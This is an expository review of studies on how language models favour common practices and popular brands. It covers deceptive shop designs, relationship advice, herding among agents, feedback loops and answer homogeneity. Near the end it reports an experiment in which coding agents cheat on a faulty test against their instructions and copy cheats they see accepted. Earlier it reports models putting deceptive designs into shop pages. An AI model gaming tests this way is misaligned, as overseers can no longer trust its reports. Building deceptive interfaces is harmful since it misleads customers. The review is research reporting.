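None of these prompts requested deception, but they all told the model to make the component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website". If real shops often use deceptive designs, a model that includes one is partly following instructions, so the result doesn't show that the model treats such designs as acceptable. A shopkeeper who publishes the page will still mislead customers.

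The models used a different mix of tricks from real shops. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of 11,000 shopping sites. Social pressure and appeals to urgency or loss made up 91% of the deceptive designs on those sites but 14% of the models' designs. Misleading presentation, such as hidden information or manipulative use of colour, made up 5.6% on the real sites and 63.2% in the models' work.

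Part of this difference comes from the method. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to explain their designs, and used the explanations to decide which designs were deceptive. For example, they counted 226 uses of colour to influence shoppers, about a fifth of all the deceptive designs. A bright red button may look harmless until the model explains that red will "create urgency", and some readers will doubt that it is deceptive even then. The models also generated isolated components, which have little room for messages about what other customers are buying.

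A model may also include these designs because it is trying to serve the shop. The effect of the business goals fits this explanation. The models also gave reasons such as attracting clicks and boosting sales, which concern what works rather than what other shops do, although a model's explanation may not reflect what produced the design. The pattern across components roughly fits too. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels, where a shop has less to gain. But real shops have the same incentives, so copying them could produce a similar pattern.

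Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing the prompt, using two of the models and six kinds of component. Including a list of human values, such as informed consent and privacy, lowered the share of components with a deceptive design from 54.2% to 38.9%. A plain instruction to avoid deception lowered it to 48.6%. With only 72 components for each prompt, the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that the list of values works best.

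To isolate prevalence inference, researchers could remove the instruction to resemble real shops and tell the model that either 10% or 90% of shops hide the button for cancelling a membership. Both prompts would give the same figure for the money this makes. If the model hid the button more often in the 90% version, it would be responding to how common the practice is rather than how profitable it is. Researchers could also ask the model separately whether hiding the button is fair to customers, to see whether its judgment changed along with its design.

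### When models depart from what a community advises

Models often fail to give the relationship advice that is most common in one large community. For *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), van Nuenen collected 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe their problems and readers vote on the replies. He gave each post to four inexpensive models and compared their advice with the highest-voted suitable comment.

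He measured how strongly a reply favoured ending the relationship by counting words:

leave ratio = "leave" words / ("leave" words + "stay" words)

The "leave" words include "break up" and "walk away", and the "stay" words include "communicate" and "compromise". The second column covers 153 posts on which at least 70% of comments leaned towards leaving, mostly because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety.

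| Source of advice | All posts | Posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling and told her to make an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

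All four models classified the problem as harmful in 891 posts, but their average leave ratio on those posts was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community. Van Nuenen concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the case, and thinks safety training is the most likely reason.

Van Nuenen's figures support a general reluctance to advise leaving better than a ceiling. Between the two columns, the models' leave ratios rose by 40% to 70% and the community's by 50%, so the models responded to the clearer cases about as strongly as the community did, but from a lower starting point. He also selected the 153 posts because their comments favoured leaving, which would raise the community's score and widen the gap even if the models were no more cautious on those posts than elsewhere.

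Van Nuenen stresses that the community isn't a reliable standard for good advice either. Its members hear only one side of the story and don't know whether the person can afford to leave, and the voting rewards certainty. People who can see earlier votes and comments also don't judge independently, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it looks. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the posts with strong agreement but only 8% of all posts, which suggests that the community is most certain about the kinds of story it knows best.

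Models may still be recommending whatever is common, even though they disagree with this forum, because the advice that is common there may be unusual elsewhere. Counsellors and magazine columnists may more often suggest talking things through, so a model trained on all this text could follow the most common advice overall while disagreeing with Reddit. Van Nuenen acknowledges that he can't fully separate this kind of averaging from the effects of safety training. When he prompted the models to reply as members of the forum would, the gap in leave ratio shrank by 38%. The models had evidently learned something about the forum's usual advice that they didn't use by default, which fits either explanation.

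The study also measures how common a piece of advice is, not how common the partner's behaviour is. An adviser would make a prevalence inference if it told the woman that many husbands check their wives' phones, so hers is doing nothing wrong. Counting "leave" and "stay" words can't detect that. Such reassurance could begin like one of the published replies, which GPT-4.1-nano wrote to someone who, according to the top comment, was being manipulated by an older partner. It said, "It's normal for couples to have disagreements and differences". But the reply then warned that a conflict over core values could cause lasting dissatisfaction, so it didn't present the situation as fine on the grounds that disagreements are common.

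A better test would add a sentence to the post about the husband, saying that either 20% or 80% of married people monitor their partner's phone. The model would then judge whether his behaviour was acceptable and advise the woman on what to do. A merely cautious model would give the same mild advice in both versions, whereas one that treated common behaviour as acceptable would judge him more leniently in the 80% version. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would help to explain the caution. The habit of recommending that couples talk things through probably came from the base model's training text if the base model already tended to do it, and from later training if only the assistant did.

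## How recommendations favour what is already popular

When an assistant recommends a product and people buy it, the product becomes more popular, which can then look like a reason to recommend it again. Software that suggests films, songs and products had this problem long before chatbots did. A recommender has popularity bias if it shows popular items more than their merit or fit warrants.

### The loop in an ordinary recommender

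Suppose a website for landlords lists its lease templates with the most downloaded first. Most landlords take one from near the top. The website then updates the list using those downloads, which keeps the same templates at the top. Some of the downloads result from the list's order, so the site's operators would be wrong to treat every download as a sign of what landlords prefer.

The finding that this loop can make people's choices more alike without serving them better comes from a simulation. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created communities of 100 simulated users. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one item. Every item had a fixed value to each user, called its utility. Users knew most of this value in advance (98% on average), while the recommender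 had to infer it from their choices. A user picked the item with the highest score on

known value × n^(−0.8)

where n is the item's place in the recommended list. The second factor reflects the fact that people click more on what they see first. It is 1 for the top item and about 0.16 for the tenth, so a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as good.

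Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders in a simulation. One ranked items by overall popularity. Three personalised their rankings, one using items' attributes, another the choices of a user's social contacts, and the third patterns in everyone's choices. For comparison, a fifth ranked items at random, and an "ideal" sixth ranked them by their true utility, which no real system could know. They trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds, in one version of the simulation, and retrained them in every round after the tenth in the other.

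To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They then calculated the Jaccard index of the pair's choices:

J = number of items both users chose / number of items either user chose

If two users have each chosen 50 items and share 10 of them, J is 10/90, or 0.11. If they share 25, J is 25/75, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so Chaney and colleagues compared each pair's J with what it would have been under ideal recommendations.

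After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike, then gradually returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than that, and the effect grew with each cycle without a matching gain in utility. When the researchers paired users at random instead, ranking by popularity made users the most alike.

Utility failed to keep up because the system was learning from choices that its own list had influenced. This reinforced its existing recommendations and taught it little about the items it ranked low. The effect does little harm to people with common tastes, but people with unusual tastes see items that suit others at the top of the list and sometimes pick them because of their position. In the simulation, the users whose choices had converged most generally lost the most utility relative to the ideal.

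The simulated users' tastes never changed, so the size of the effect in a real shop could be quite different. The problem may also be fixable, since weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence raised utility and made users less alike in a preliminary test.

### Popularity from merit and popularity from exposure

How popular something becomes depends on how many people see it as well as on how much they like it:

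number of choices = number of people who see it × share of them who choose it

Suppose 1,000 landlords see template A and 10% download it, while 200 see template B and 30% download it. A has 100 downloads and B has 60, although B appealed to three times as large a share of those who saw it. A is ahead only because the site showed it to more people. (Even the download rate measures only what landlords like, and a template may appeal to them because it is harsh on tenants.)

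Popularity is a better guide to quality when buyers have compared the alternatives and learned how well their choice works, as with the roofers' boots. An established brand may also have a record that a new one lacks. A recommender that favours well-known brands is therefore not necessarily biased. One way to test whether it favours them more than quality justifies is to change a product's brand name and nothing else.

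### What a familiar name is worth when the products match

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) lists of ten skincare products. In each list, one product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine came from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description of ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a random choice would have picked it in about 67.

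That dominance disappeared when the invented brand had clearly better specifications. In those head-to-head comparisons, the models chose the real brand less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half of its comparisons if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

The perfect score shows how consistently the models used the name, but not how much weight they gave it. A shopper with only a slight preference for a known brand would also choose it every time if nothing else differed, and that would be reasonable. The break-even points measure that weight better, and they are small.

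But these figures are averages over models that behaved very differently. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o mini chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5% as the advantage grew, so a better rating alone was never enough to make it favour the invented brand over the familiar one.

In another experiment, Chu and Hou varied the specifications widely and found that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings. This figure depends on how much the products differ. Among products with middling specifications, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and invented ones 5.6. The name mattered most when products were similar in quality, and shoppers often choose between such products.

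Advertising followed a similar pattern. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand cited made-up clinical evidence, but recovered to 94% when all nine did, because the claims no longer distinguished one rival from another.

A test with full product pages found a smaller effect. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, had four models rank five pages for each of 24 shopping questions, and changed only the brand and product names on one of the pages. That page fell from an average rank of 3.21 under its real names to 3.65 under invented ones. When the researchers kept an invented product name and swapped in other real brands, better-known brands did no better than lesser-known ones, but both ranked above an invented brand. Whether the models recognised a brand evidently mattered much more than how famous it was. Some caution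 about an unknown name is sensible, but it puts new companies at a disadvantage.

### Which brands reach the answer

Shoppers usually ask an open question and leave the assistant to supply the brands. Monaco and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 such questions in Italian about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They collected 19,200 answers, half of them with web search turned on. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

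The models named and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it, so web search did not help lesser-known brands. One reason may be that GPT-5.5 sometimes put brand names into its first search, before seeing any results. Among the travel brands mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in that first search, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth.

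These figures don't measure quality, so some of the difference may be deserved. They also cover only brands that at least one model mentioned five times or more, which leaves out the brands that assistants ignore completely.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) avoided that gap in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* by starting with a list of 533 brands. They sorted the brands into five tiers using outside sources such as industry rankings, then ran about 37,000 requests through versions of GPT and Claude that could search the web. The researchers work for a company called Unusual and address their advice to marketers. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, and the last covers all the runs.

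| Tier | Turned up in searches for a relevant request | Recommended once it had turned up | Brands that never turned up in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 40% | 0% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 47% | 0% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 35% | 12% |
| Specialists | 8% | 25% | 48% |
| Regional brands | 3% | 13% | 52% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough chance that the assistant recommends a given brand. It is about 31% for a leader, 28% for a challenger, 8% for a mid-market brand, 2% for a specialist and less than 1% for a regional brand. Most of the gap arises during the search. Leaders were about 25 times as likely as regional brands to appear in the search, but only three times as likely to be recommended once they appeared.

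Some of that gap probably reflects good advice. Jack and colleagues counted a request as relevant to every brand in the same sector, but a French accounting product is a poor recommendation for an American buyer. Regional brands turned up much more often when the request mentioned their home region.

An assistant can also keep recommending the same names even when they aren't the most popular choices worldwide. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an audit called ChoiceEval, which asks 207 questions on each of ten topics, from running shoes to universities. The questions represent nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget and people who care about sustainability. The researchers ran the audit in March 2025 on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all since replaced by newer models. For each topic, they identified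 the name that appeared most often among a model's first five recommendations. Averaged over the topics, that name appeared in 76% of GPT-4o's answers, 71% of Gemini's and 70% of DeepSeek's.

A high figure is less surprising in a small market. If a product has only ten serious makers, five names drawn at random will include any given maker half the time. But popularity does not easily explain which names the models recommend most. Tesla appeared in about 90% of each model's answers on electric cars, although the Chinese company BYD sells more of them. Nine of the ten cities GPT-4o recommended most for a weekend away were in the United States, although none of the ten cities that international travellers visit most are there.

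Rienecker and colleagues worked in Sweden but asked their questions in English, so the models may have assumed an American user. If so, popularity among Americans could explain many of the models' favourites. A claim that something is popular should therefore say among whom.

### Why one study found little popularity bias

In September 2026, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues reported "very limited evidence" of popularity bias in a study of six models, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They asked each model for up to five brands in five categories, including cordless drills, hiking jackets and cat food, and repeated each request 40 times with web search turned off. They measured popularity by salience, a market-research score for how readily a brand comes to mind.

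The two most salient cruise lines did well, but in the other categories salience had little to do with the recommendations. Some large brands never appeared, such as L.L.Bean for hiking jackets and Craftsman for drills. For these two products, the models tended to recommend premium brands.

Yet Malthouse and colleagues also found that brands with more Google searches were recommended more prominently, with a correlation of 0.63. Search volume was the strongest predictor they tested, and it is essentially what Monaco and colleagues called popularity, so much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined that word. The two measures can easily differ, since many people know brands they would never consider buying, whereas someone who searches for a brand may be considering it.

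The studies also covered different ranges of brands. Salience scores were available mainly for the leading brands in each category, so Malthouse and colleagues mostly compared famous brands with one another. The large differences in Jack and colleagues' audit were between famous and obscure brands. Among the better-known brands, their results resemble those of Malthouse and colleagues, because challengers won recommendations more often than category leaders when both had appeared. The page test by Monaco and colleagues is consistent with this, as brands benefited from being recognised but not from extra fame. Being known may get a brand considered, with further popularity adding little, though no single study tested this directly.

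Recommendations can lack variety even when popularity bias is weak. In the study by Malthouse and colleagues, the same five drill brands appeared in all 240 lists, so a shopper who consulted a second assistant would have seen them again.

The choice widened when requests described the user's needs. Craftsman never appeared without such descriptions, but it appeared in 35% of lists when the requests described particular users, such as a hobbyist who builds things at weekends. It appeared in 81% when the prompt borrowed language from the brand's own marketing, which shows that the models already had information about the brand. Monaco and colleagues also found a somewhat weaker link between popularity and mentions when the question described the buyer.

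### How a small lead becomes a cascade

The brand audits put each question to an assistant separately. If assistants can see what others have recommended, a chance lead can sustain itself. In a hypothetical example, agents choose between two songs, one after another. If they couldn't see earlier choices, 60% would choose the better song. Seeing how many earlier agents chose each song raises the leading song's chance by 20 percentage points, so the better song's chance is 80% when it is ahead and 40% when it is behind.

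The first agent has a 40% chance of picking the worse song. If that happens, the worse song leads by one, and the next agent will pick it with a probability of 60%. When a lead grows with probability p at each step and shrinks otherwise, and p is more than a half, the chance that a lead of m will ever disappear is

((1 − p) / p)^m

When p is 0.6, the chance is 67% for a lead of one, 13% for a lead of five and 2% for a lead of ten. Across all possible sequences, the worse song has about a 23% chance of gaining a lead that it never loses. About 60% of later agents then choose it, and anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that most agents thought it was better.

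Suppose the totals add only 5 points instead of 20. The better song then has a 55% chance of being chosen even when it is behind, so the worse song's lead shrinks by an average of 0.1 per agent and eventually disappears. A cascade corrects itself if the difference in appeal outweighs the influence of the totals.

### Herding among recommending agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. The study adapted the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

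For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no counts, which measured each song's appeal without any influence. Eight groups of 720 saw the counts beside titles in random order, and eight more saw the most recommended songs listed first. Every group's counts started at zero, and no group saw another's. This design separates appeal from exposure, which the brand audits could not do for real markets.

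For every model, groups using that model differed in their favourites far more than chance would explain when the counts were visible. If only appeal mattered, their favourites should have been similar. The table shows how well a song's appeal in the group without counts and its share of recommendations from the first 30 agents each predicted its success. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The figures for people come from the original Music Lab data.

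| Who was choosing | Counts shown: appeal | Counts shown: first 30 | Most popular first: appeal | Most popular first: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

When people saw the counts but not a ranked list, a song's appeal predicted its success much better than the first 30 choices did. For the models, the first 30 choices usually predicted success better than appeal did. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when the most popular songs were listed first. The choices of its first 30 agents predicted the later results almost perfectly (0.998), while appeal hardly predicted them (0.118).

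Copying doesn't explain all of the match between early and late choices. Agents running on the same model tend to like the same songs, so their choices would match to some extent even if none of them saw the counts. The differences between parallel groups are stronger evidence of herding, because those groups had the same model and the same songs.

The agents were choosing songs to recommend to others, so it was reasonable for them to pay some attention to the counts. But later counts included recommendations that agents had made partly because of earlier counts, so they overstated how many agents had judged a song independently.

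In 15 of the 16 Music Lab groups, people's choices moved back towards the more appealing songs in the second half. The models showed no such consistent correction, and when the most popular songs came first, their average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because people listened to different songs and chose which to download, whereas the models read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a correction might have appeared in longer runs.

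More capable models herded less. When the most popular songs were listed first, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and how far its groups' choices departed from the songs' appeal was −0.85. GPT-5's choices departed about as far as people's did. Newer models may well do better still on a task this simple, but even the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

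Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding, but did not eliminate it. An agent could recommend only songs it had opened from the list of titles, so a good song that few agents opened had little chance to catch up.

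## How advice changes what is common

In the song experiment, each recommendation added one to a count that the next agent saw. An assistant's advice can also influence later advice without a visible count. If landlords ask an assistant to draft their leases, the late-fee clause it usually writes ends up in more leases. Some of those leases appear online, where developers collect text to train later models. A tenant who then asks one of those models what is normal gets an answer based partly on an assistant's earlier advice.

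### A simple model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A share x of landlords charge a late fee after five days, and the rest wait thirty. In each round, a fraction a of landlords adopt whichever clause an assistant recommends, while the others keep the one they have. The assistant recommends the five-day clause with probability

r = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

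and the share in the next round is

new x = (1 − a) × x + a × r

Here γ is the power to which preference training can raise a base model's probabilities. If γ is 1, the assistant recommends each clause as often as landlords use it. If γ is greater than 1, it recommends the more common clause more often than landlords use it.

Suppose x starts at 0.60 and a is 0.3. If γ is 3, the assistant recommends the five-day clause 77% of the time, so the share of landlords who use it rises to 65% after one round. The share reaches 72% after the second round, 78% after the third and 98% after the tenth, although no landlord has learned anything new about late fees. If γ is 1, the share stays at 60%.

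The clause spreads only because it started with a majority. If it had started at 40%, its share would have fallen to 35%, 28% and 22% over three rounds. The fraction of landlords who follow the advice, a, affects how fast the share changes but not whether it rises or falls. If a were 0.1, three rounds would take the share from 60% to 66%.

The result is very sensitive to γ. With a γ of 1.06, the earlier estimate for a reply of 100 tokens, the share would rise to only 60.5% in three rounds. For answers of a word or two, γ could be much higher. The model also assumes that the assistant always has an accurate, current figure for the share, but a real assistant is trained on text that may be years old and may describe leases inaccurately.

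An assistant could also consider how good each clause is. Let w be the weight it gives the five-day clause relative to the thirty-day one, so that with a w of ½ it would recommend the five-day clause half as often as the other if both were equally common. Then

r = w × x^γ / (w × x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

The table shows the share of landlords with the five-day clause, starting from 60%.

| How the assistant chooses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
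|---|---|---|---|
| Matches frequency (γ = 1, w = 1) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Exaggerates frequency (γ = 3, w = 1) | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| Matches frequency and weighs merit (γ = 1, w = ½) | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Exaggerates frequency and weighs merit (γ = 3, w = ½) | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Never recommends the clause (w = 0) | 42% | 29% | 21% |

When γ is 1, any preference for the better clause makes the worse one decline. When γ is 3, halving the weight of the worse clause slows its spread but doesn't stop it. For any γ above 1, the worse clause keeps spreading if

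x / (1 − x) > (1/w)^(1/(γ − 1))

With a γ of 3 and a w of ½, a worse clause spreads when its share of the market is above 59%. Even if the assistant gave the better clause ten times the weight of the worse one, the worse one would still spread if its share were above 76%. An assistant that considers merit can therefore keep promoting a bad clause because it is so common. An assistant that checked Massachusetts law would behave as in the last row.

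### Publishing what is typical and publishing what passes a test

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies a related loop, in which models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Riis analyzes n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous n − 1 words in a collection of text. Exact proofs are possible for these models, but they are much simpler than the models behind chatbots, and Riis doesn't claim that the two behave alike.

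In the basic version, a model learns from the collection and writes new text that replaces some or all of it, and then the next model learns from the result. Nobody selects what goes in. A word's expected frequency stays the same from round to round, like x when γ is 1. But each new batch of text is a finite sample, and a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability

(1 − p)^M

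A word that appears once in every 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000 words. If the batch replaces the whole collection, the word is permanently lost. Riis calls these random changes "drift", the term for a similar process in genetics. In a test on the writings of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, only 41% to 47% of the distinct words survived twelve rounds of full replacement. When each round replaced a quarter of the text, more than 80% survived. An assistant that only matched frequencies could lose rare practices, including good ones, in the same way.

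Riis then compares two rules for what enters the collection. Under descriptive publication, models publish what they generate without applying any standard of quality. Under normative publication, the text must first do well on a test, such as a check that a proof is valid or that a program works. If a model would have chosen a continuation with probability p, the test changes this to

q = p × w / V

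where w is the chance that text continuing this way will pass, and V is the average chance of passing across all the options. This is the same calculation as the merit version of the share model with a γ of 1.

The two rules lead to different outcomes because a model with a short memory can't reproduce connections between distant passages. For example, a late-fee clause on page six of a lease may depend on a definition on page one. Under descriptive publication, nothing restores the connections that the model misses. Riis proves that the text can settle only into a state where short patterns explain everything, and looking several words ahead gives a model no advantage. Under normative publication, a test that favours text with long-range connections preserves them. The proof covers tests that make weaker text less likely to enter the collection, not tests that exclude it completely.

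A later model trained to predict the published text would then learn the filtered frequencies, whether or not the filter was good. Riis warns that although tests can check programs and proofs for correctness, filtering ordinary prose may just reinforce what editors and readers already prefer. If an editor approves a template lease because it looks familiar, common clauses gain a further advantage, as they do when γ is above 1. The editor can avoid this by checking the lease against the statute.

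### How people and an AI could lock in a false belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people and AI models could reinforce each other's opinions until a false belief becomes very hard to dislodge. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each takes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The AI also learns what each person believes and gives it weight λ₁, while each person learns what the AI believes and gives it weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

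Everyone in the model mistakes what they hear for independent evidence, much as someone might count copies of one template lease as separate decisions. The AI's belief already includes what each person told it, so people who consult the AI count their own evidence twice. They then report their increased confidence to the AI, which counts the evidence again. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by

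(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially. New measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence per round, so they can't correct errors in the early measurements. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for this to happen.

That seemingly low threshold depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If the AI instead gave all 100 users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each opinion tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking could counteract the loop.

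They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, the opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. But the prompts told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and one model played every part, so its own leanings may have influenced the result.

#### What the WildChat data show

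Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics and religion. Over time, this variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

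They also examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version had learned from people's recent opinions and was passing them back, the trend in variety should have turned downwards at the switch. On the main measure it did at all three dates, but at one of them four of the five other measures showed no significant effect.

This method assumes that other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch is probably due to the switch. That helps rule out slow changes, such as a shift in who used the site. But a new version may differ in its abilities and style as well as in the opinions it has learned, and any of these differences could affect what people write about. The data therefore can't show that the feedback loop caused the drop.

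Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same people changed. After updates, variety was lower on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their measure counts the concepts people mention, not what people believe about them, so it doesn't show that anyone adopted a false belief. They suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies, which would provide stronger evidence of cause.

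### How alike different assistants' answers are

If half the landlords in a city used an assistant that favoured the five-day clause and half used one that favoured thirty days, the effects would partly cancel out. The loop would be stronger if all assistants gave the same advice.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar AI models' answers are. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a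 metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that example, the baseline and the conclusion about remedies. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, while others used images such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the answers contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters Jiang and colleagues had described. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

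The correction affects which remedy to choose, because rare answers show that alternatives are available without retraining. But it does little to ease concern about feedback, since an answer that already appears 80% or 90% of the time could easily become even more common.

The dispute about the baseline is over what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request usually score higher because they share a topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed *different* ideas in response to the same request, the median was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity,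 and without their answers for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models were unusually repetitive.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (October 2026) gave 23 open models a different set of requests, 390 in 13 languages, and compared their answers with those volunteers had written.

| Two answers to the same request, from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
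| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

In the fairest comparison, answers from two models were more alike than answers from two people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. There were only about three human answers per request, and a shared chatbot style could explain part of the gap. A person who wants a second opinion would still get more variety from asking a different model than from asking the same one again.

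The disagreement about remedies began with min-p sampling, a method that changes how a model selects each word. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 when the model used min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as concluding that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", and object that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, particularly because data from min-p's inventors don't show that it increases variety.

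They tried rewording the request instead, such as by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers that a model could classify by idea, the strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers that the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Rewording therefore helps, but it is uncertain how much it broadens the ideas. The two teams may disagree less than the dispute suggests, because another version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls methods that need no retraining "an important part of the solution" and presents training as a further part.

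### When an accepted cheat becomes a licence

So far the evidence on feedback has come mostly from models and usage records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and directly observed conduct spreading among them. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to tailor the code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

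When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents shared a record of their code, which a program labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat also raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

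The label meant only that the code had passed the tests, but many agents treated it as permission to break the rule. Among agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when told in their instructions that code passing the tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. In another experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A tenant could make a similar mistake by assuming that a clause must be lawful because landlords use it and nobody has stopped them.

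Permission doesn't explain all of the copying, since most agents still copied the cheat after the audit. The record also contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. The first example also had more effect than later ones. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. The agents therefore responded more to whether an accepted example existed than to how common cheating was.

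Vaid also set up networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One agent was set to cheat from the start. When honest agents gave no warnings, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, as each new cheat became an example for others. When honest agents gave warnings, it stayed to 12%. But on another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread even when other agents can see it.

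### Which links researchers have observed

For advice to change what is common among people, an assistant must favour common practices, people must follow its advice, and later assistants must learn from what they do. Researchers have partly observed the first condition. For example, the brand audits found that assistants often recommend well-known products, but nobody has measured γ for contract clauses.

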